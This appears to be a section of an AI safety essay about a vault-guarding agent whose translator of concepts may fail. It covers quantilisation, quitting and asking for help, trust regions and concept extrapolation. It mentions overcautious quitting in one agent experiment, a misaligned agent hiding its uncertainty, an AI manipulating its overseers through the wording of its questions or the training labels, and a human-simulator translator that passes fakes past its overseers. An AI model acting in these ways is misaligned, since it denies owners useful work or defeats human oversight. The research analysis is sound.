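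When the hypotheses disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. In theory these requests become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a real system. An ensemble could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses.

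### Choosing at random among good plans

Another way to limit the damage is to cap how much the agent can favour any one plan. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's method for doing this, which she called quantilisation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it as ranking the options in a reference distribution by expected utility and drawing at random from the top fraction q.

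By definition, quantilisation can multiply the probability of a plan by at most 1/q, so if the reference policy causes an expected harm of c, the quantiliser causes an expected harm of at most c/q. This bound holds even if the designers can't recognise the harm, as long as the harm is never negative, so that one plan's benefits can't cancel another's damage.

For the vault, i​t is possible to compare ranking by translated utility with ranking by penalised utility at λ = 1. These are the owner's expected true utilities:

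| q | Ranked by translated utility | Ranked by penalised utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 6.19 | 6.19 |
| 0.1 | 6.95 | 6.99 |
| 0.01 | 6.54 | 6.94 |
| 0.001 | 2.80 | 6.40 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With q = 0.1, the owner gets almost as much as if the agent always chose plan B. The error penalty also makes the result much less sensitive to the choice of q, because it moves plan C to the bottom of the ranking. The agent always chooses plan D only when q is as small as plan D's probability.

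*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar agent, which picks at random among all the states whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least δ. If a fraction x of states show a false reward, the paper sets δ = 1 − √x. With one false state in 10,000, δ is 0.99. If at least 1% of all states have an observed reward of 0.99 or more, the agent has at most a 1% chance of picking a false one. This limit rises to 100%, and so guarantees nothing, if there are as many false states as states the agent can pick from.

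*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of how to estimate the expected error and decide how much risk to accept. A cautious q also limits the agent to doing not much better than the best plans its reference already produces fairly often. The agent will almost never pick an excellent plan that the reference produces once in a million times.

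The factors of 1/q multiply if the agent quantilises separately at each step of a plan. With q = 0.5 and ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 1,024 times more likely than under the reference distribution. The bound is also only as good as that distribution. If the designers use an imitator that gives plan D a probability of 1%, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that ranks plans by penalised utility will choose plan D every time.

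## Acting on a warning and enlarging the trust region

Even a cautious agent will sometimes find that its plan leads to a flagged state, or that it is already in one. It can then choose another plan, stop, fall back on a policy that people trust, or ask someone for help. None of these is safe in every situation, and each can have drawbacks for the owner.

### Other plans, stopping and falling back

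Choosing another plan is often the easiest response. With a threshold of 1, a flag on plan C sends the agent to plan B, which is the best plan for the owner. For this to be safe, the detector has to flag a plan before the agent commits to it, and F has to translate the replacement correctly. An agent that keeps trying plans until one passes may find one that the detector misses. Suppose that 90% of the highest-scoring plans end in untranslatable states, and that the detector flags 95% of those plans and 5% of the others. The first plan to pass then has a 32% chance of being untranslatable. It would be safer for the agent to ask for help after a few flags.

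Stopping is safe if the current state will stay acceptable without further action. If the agent stops before plan B begins, the diamond stays on its pedestal, but if it stops halfway through, the diamond is left on a trolley between two compartments while thieves are in the building. A surgical robot that stops in the middle of an operation has the same problem.

A fallback policy has to be safe to start from the agent's current state, which may not be a state people tested it in. For example, shutting the doors is sensible while the thieves are outside, but once they are inside it may lock them in with the diamond.

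An agent therefore needs to look for a safe exit before it starts a plan. If plan B has no safe stopping point between compartments, the agent should ask before the diamond leaves its pedestal. The exit must also be inside the trust region, because the agent relies on F to judge whether the exit is safe.

### Letting language models quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested stopping on 12 language models, using 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. For example, one user asks the agent to give delivery access to Alice Smith without making clear which person they mean.

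Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The ordinary set didn't mention quitting, and the second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from its next action or didn't know enough about the task or situation to act safely. Another language model then scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table compares the ordinary instructions with the detailed ones for four of the models and for all 12:

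| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

A few extra sentences made the agents much safer, but the small average loss of helpfulness is misleading. The six proprietary models, which gained most in safety, lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open models gained about 0.04 and mostly kept going. The tasks were also ones where carrying on was likely to cause trouble, and the models were not very helpful on them even without the extra sentences, whereas an agent that quit 72% of the time on ordinary tasks would be nearly useless.

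Plaut, who worked on the experiment, notes that it can't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of telling a model to be careful. The experiment also relied on the models to notice that something was missing. The request about Alice Smith is obviously ambiguous, whereas F translates plan C as good news.

### Asking someone who knows better

Asking a person can preserve more value than stopping, because they may approve the plan. Sometimes it is the only way to find out what people want. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that trained on clear worktops and now finds a vase on one. Its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. He argues that having someone watch every action instead becomes impractical with many agents, and that people may react too slowly to prevent harm.

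*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses when an agent can ask for help less and less often without becoming dangerous. At each step the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if action a is taken on input x. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances over all T steps, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

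The agent never observes μ. It learns only from the mentor, so it needs some reason to believe that advice about one input applies to another. The assumption that provides this, local generalisation, is that for some constant L

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where π_m(x) is the mentor's action for input x. In other words, if two inputs are similar, the right action for one is nearly as safe for the other. Suppose L is 0.5 and the agent has already asked about an input at a distance of 0.01. Reusing that advice lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005. That sounds small, but over 1,000 such steps an agent with a perfect mentor could see its overall chance fall below 1%.

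This assumption is not enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable. The agent then mostly follows a standard learning method and asks when an input is too unlike those it has asked about. As T grows, both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

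That result compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't fully capture actions that lead to a different future. In earlier work, *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to avoid irreversible states and to ask for help if they entered one. This works when a robot arm pushes an object off a table, because someone can pick the object up. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to actions that nobody can undo. This guarantee is weaker because the average regret per step goes to zero but total regret may keep growing.

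The main difficulty for the vault is that all these guarantees only compare the agent with the mentor. If a mentor who doesn't understand the new states has only a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent with the same chance has a regret of zero. Local generalisation is also doubtful when a real diamond and a fake look alike. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs perfect measurements of similarity, which is unrealistic.

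The agent must also describe the situation to the owner, but it can't rely on F to do so, because a flag means that F may be wrong. If it asks, "May I make the diamond exceptionally secure?", the owner will say yes to plan C. A useful question must include evidence that doesn't pass through F, such as raw measurements or a slow explanation of the unfamiliar parts. If the owner still doesn't understand, the safe answer is usually no, provided the agent has an acceptable alternative, although refusing also loses any benefit the plan would have had.

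An agent might also choose not to ask for help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty. He says asking for help should be part of training an aligned agent, when uncertainty about its objective gives the agent a reason to ask.

### Confusion and conflict

In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes observes that a good human assistant acts conservatively, or stops and asks, when surprised or torn over a decision. He thinks designers could build detectors for similar conditions in an AI whose design resembles the brain's neocortex. The essay is openly speculative, but it separates being surprised from being torn, and the two call for different responses.

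Byrnes describes confusion as a conflict between two parts of the AI's world model that have both predicted well in the past. One predicts that something will happen and the other predicts that it won't. He expects this to be easy to detect by monitoring the algorithm, even if nobody can tell what the confusion is about. But he isn't sure how to respond, because the AI's basic concepts might be breaking down or it might just have a harmless misunderstanding about proteins. He tentatively suggests pausing only when the confusion involves something critical to safety, such as the AI's idea of its supervisor's corrections.

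A detector of this kind could warn that the predictor is unreliable. It wouldn't necessarily detect a bad translation, because the machine can model plan C accurately even though the owner has no concept for it. The detector could also miss a human simulator, which may predict the owner's beliefs very accurately.

Conflict, which is closer to the problem of values, occurs when one part of a plan has a high predicted reward and another has a very low one. Byrnes suggests giving every part a veto, so that a plan scores only as much as its worst part. Suppose both parts of plan A are worth 6, while plan B has one part worth 11 for the stronger compartment and one worth 4 for moving the diamond past the thieves. Averaging gives plan A 6 and plan B 7.5, but the veto gives them 6 and 4. The agent therefore picks plan A, and the owner loses 0.9 in true utility.

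The veto also needs a default for when every option looks bad. Byrnes proposes doing nothing, mainly because nobody would yet trust the AI to choose something cleverer. A reader suggests that the AI instead keep its options open while gathering information, and Byrnes agrees that freezing forever would eventually be a bad strategy.

### When to widen the region

An agent wastes value each time it stops to ask about a harmless state. The designers can reduce this waste by finding flagged states where F is already accurate, or by retraining F to be accurate in more of them.

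Numerical optimisation has a standard rule for deciding how far to trust a model. Suppose an algorithm is trying to maximise a function f that is costly to evaluate. It builds a simple model m of f near its current position x and trusts the model only within a certain radius. It picks the most promising step p inside that radius, evaluates f there, and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one:

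ρ = (f(x + p) − f(x)) / (m(x + p) − m(x))

A common version of the rule then works like this:

- If ρ is below 1/4, cut the radius to a quarter of its size.
- If ρ is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, double the radius.
- Otherwise, leave the radius alone.

The algorithm takes the step only if f really improves.

Applying this to the vault is an inference, but a natural one. Translated utility is the model, true utility is the function, and the threshold τ on estimated error acts as the radius. Starting from plan A, the other plans give these ratios:

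| Plan | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 3.5 | −3.1 | −0.89 |
| D | 3.8 | −5.1 | −1.34 |

If the threshold τ is 1, plan B is allowed and its ratio leaves τ unchanged. The threshold would have to double three more times to admit plan C. Plan D is already inside the trust region because its estimated error is only 0.3, so the rule would help only once someone evaluated plan D. Plan D's ratio would then cut τ to 0.25, which would exclude both plan D and plan B, leaving only plan A. A single threshold can't exclude one bad plan without also excluding good plans with higher estimated errors.

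Measuring the actual improvement is the hard part. If the owner judges the outcome by reading F's translation of it, actual and predicted improvement are always equal, so ρ is always 1. The region then keeps growing however bad the translation is. Judging by the camera footage has the same effect whenever the footage is a convincing fake.

The measurement therefore needs evidence independent of F. The owner could walk into the vault, have a jeweller test the stone, or see whether anyone will buy it. For a less tangible value, such as whether patients are better off, the nearest equivalent might be the patients' own considered judgment some months later, together with evidence about their health. None of these checks measures true utility directly, and slower checks tend to be better.

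A bad trial also does much more harm here. The optimisation algorithm can reject a step and return to where it was, but measuring plan D's ratio requires carrying out the plan and suffering its consequences. The designers could rehearse plan B with a glass replica, or have people study a plan's predicted outcome before the agent acts. But a rehearsal is informative only if it goes wrong in the same way as the real plan, and nobody could be sure of that for plan C.

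Liaw and Plaut (2026), as summarised by Plaut, prove that an agent can sometimes enlarge its trust region without a mentor. At each step the agent either follows its learned policy or takes a safe fallback with a reward of 0. They assume the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar state, and that the reward can't change faster than a fixed rate as states become less familiar. If the reward in the most familiar state is 6 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance from it, the reward can't be negative within 3 units. The agent explores within a limited distance, learns which areas are bad, and uses the fallback further out. It can safely explore a larger region if it will operate for longer.

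If these assumptions hold and states arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero. But the agent has to see the reward after it acts, which the vault agent can't do. A small change that turns a real diamond into a fake would also break the assumption that rewards change gradually.

### Looking for states where the predictions diverge

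Checking ordinary states is a slow way to improve F, because F can already translate most of them. Viteri instead proposes training another model to find states where his two routes to the next human state disagree strongly, since these may be rare in the training data. F would then learn from those states, and the search could start again. The human in his method is the machine's own simulation of a person, so the search can run without asking a real person about every state.

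If the search raised the share of untranslatable states among the states they label from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the designers could collect 100 untranslatable states with about 1,000 labels instead of 100,000.

Retraining F only to remove disagreement could make its translations worse. When only the machine foresees a ceiling collapse, F is right to translate the present as "diamond safe", but retraining would push it towards a description from which a person would predict a crushed diamond. "The ceiling is about to fall" would be a good description, but the false "someone is about to drop a weight on the diamond" might reduce the loss just as much. A real person with access to the evidence should therefore label at least some of the states that the search finds.

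More seriously, the search would miss a human simulator, which produces no disagreement. Searching for disagreement between several different maps, or between F and direct inspection of the vault, would at least give the designers another chance to notice the simulator.

The designers also shouldn't estimate how common errors are from the states that the search finds. Those states are unusually difficult by design, so an error rate measured on them would overstate the rate for ordinary plans. After retraining, it could also understate the rate for new kinds of plan.

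### Could a safe translator extend itself forever?

The online discussion of ontology identification that gave the example of the mirror-image patient begins with a more ambitious possibility. It assumes a method that can learn from a set of easy cases and produce a translator with two guarantees. The translator outputs "safe" only when the diamond is safe, and it correctly outputs "safe" in at least one case outside the easy set. The process could then repeat:

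1. Train a translator on the easy cases.
2. Add the new cases it has correctly identified as safe to the easy set.
3. Train another predictor and translator on the larger set, and keep the earlier ones.
4. Treat a case as safe if any of the translators outputs "safe", and return to step 2.

No translator wrongly outputs "safe", so combining them can't introduce a mistake. If there is always a predictor to be found in each round that makes further progress possible, the process can stop only when it covers every case. A small amount of safe generalisation would therefore grow without limit.

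The discussion argues that this probably wouldn't work, and presents it as a reason to doubt that any method can give both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases. Extending a concept to a very strange situation depends on what people want the concept for, and the original data contained only factual questions about simple scenes. Knowing when to stop extending it would require the same information about values. The discussion reports an unsuccessful search for a formal contradiction.

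Readers found several gaps in the argument, including that the process might improve forever without covering everything. One reader imagines an essay classifier that learns in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It keeps solving new cases but never learns anything about the essays' content. The authors also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the process converges.

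The guarantee of no mistakes is also unrealistic. If each round has an independent 99% chance of adding only correct cases, the chance that 100 rounds all do so is about 37%. One proposal is to train several translators, perhaps each with a different type of sensor, and accept only cases on which they agree. As another reader points out, this doesn't help if the translators make the same mistakes. A human simulator is a particularly bad starting point, because it would add convincing fakes to the easy set and so train later translators to treat them as safe.

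Another objection is that repetition can't create information, so everything the translator learns from its own outputs must already have been implicit in the original data and the assumptions of its training method. The authors accept this, but reply that nobody knows how much the original data implies. The repeated steps might just be a slow way of working it out.

The trust region can still grow usefully, because new labels from people who have investigated the cases add information. An agent also doesn't need a translator that covers everything. One reader points out that if the translator can answer "ambiguous", a planner can look for outcomes where the diamond is clearly safe and ignore the rest. The planner would miss any good plans among the ambiguous cases, but the owner may have plenty of clear ones to choose from.

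### When human concepts stop applying

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features on which someone built a goal break down. "Concept extrapolation" means extending an old concept to a new situation. The idea of temperature, for example, can be extended in at least two ways, as a quantity in physics and as the feeling of heat or cold.

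He gives a simple version for an AI. In the training images, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". An AI that learns to change the text can produce unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. It should detect that the expression and the word no longer match, and generate one candidate reward based on the expression and another based on the word.

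There are usually far more candidate features than people realise. If an image shows the same digit twice, a person sees two features, but every curve of each digit would also work as a feature. Armstrong says unlabelled examples can show which distinctions matter. If the two digits start to differ in those examples, the AI should consider the top digit and the bottom digit as separate candidates. But the examples can't show which digit people care about.

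To see how this could help the vault agent, suppose that "secure" might mean that nobody can steal the diamond or that the owner can still use it. In training, the two always went together. The agent now has two new plans, and it can score them under each meaning:

| Plan | Nobody can steal it | The owner can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Seal it in concrete | 10 | 1 |
| Put it in a locked compartment | 5 | 5 |

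One measure from online writing about splintering takes the average of the best score achievable under each meaning, then subtracts the best average score that any single plan achieves. Here the best scores are 10 and 5, which average 7.5, and the concrete has the best average of any plan, 5.5. The gap of 2.0 is how much the agent would gain on average by learning the right meaning before choosing. If one plan were best under both meanings, the gap would be 0 and the agent wouldn't need to ask, even though the concept had splintered. The measure could therefore make a good warning signal, but it works only if the right meaning is among the candidates.

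Armstrong's suggestions for acting under such ambiguity include asking people and combining the candidates conservatively. The agent could, for example, add the logarithms of the scores, which strongly penalises a very low score under any meaning. The compartment then scores 3.2 and the concrete 2.3, although the concrete scores higher if the agent simply adds the scores. By choosing the compartment, the agent gives up the strongest protection against theft, which might have been all the owner wanted.

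Armstrong told AXRP that this kind of combination is a placeholder and won't always work. It works badly when the candidates are direct opposites. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of one candidate that always favours a higher bank balance and another that starts to favour a lower one after some irrelevant date. No compromise would satisfy both. Armstrong would ignore the second candidate unless something in the person's behaviour suggested it. This is reasonable, but it requires judging which changes are irrelevant, which may be hard for states nobody has thought about before.

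Asking people also has limits, because a powerful enough AI might predict how a question's wording would affect the answer, and so choose its own goal by choosing its questions. The online writing suggests training the AI to avoid manipulative questions, but includes the caveat that the AI could eventually learn to influence the labels used in that training as well.

Armstrong says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He sees the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, and thinks experiments are the main way to find out how well AI systems can do the same. But in some cases, people's existing values may not settle the answer. More labels won't help then, because until people decide what they value, no one can measure whether F is right and the ratio ρ has no meaning.

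Another option is to avoid creating such cases. Armstrong points out that human rights were relatively easy to extend partly because the line between humans and other animals is fairly clear. It would be harder to draw if Neanderthals were still alive. He suggests that people could draw the line generously or choose not to create beings that would blur it. In the vault, the equivalent would be to keep plan C flagged even after F improves. The owner loses little by doing this while plan B is available.
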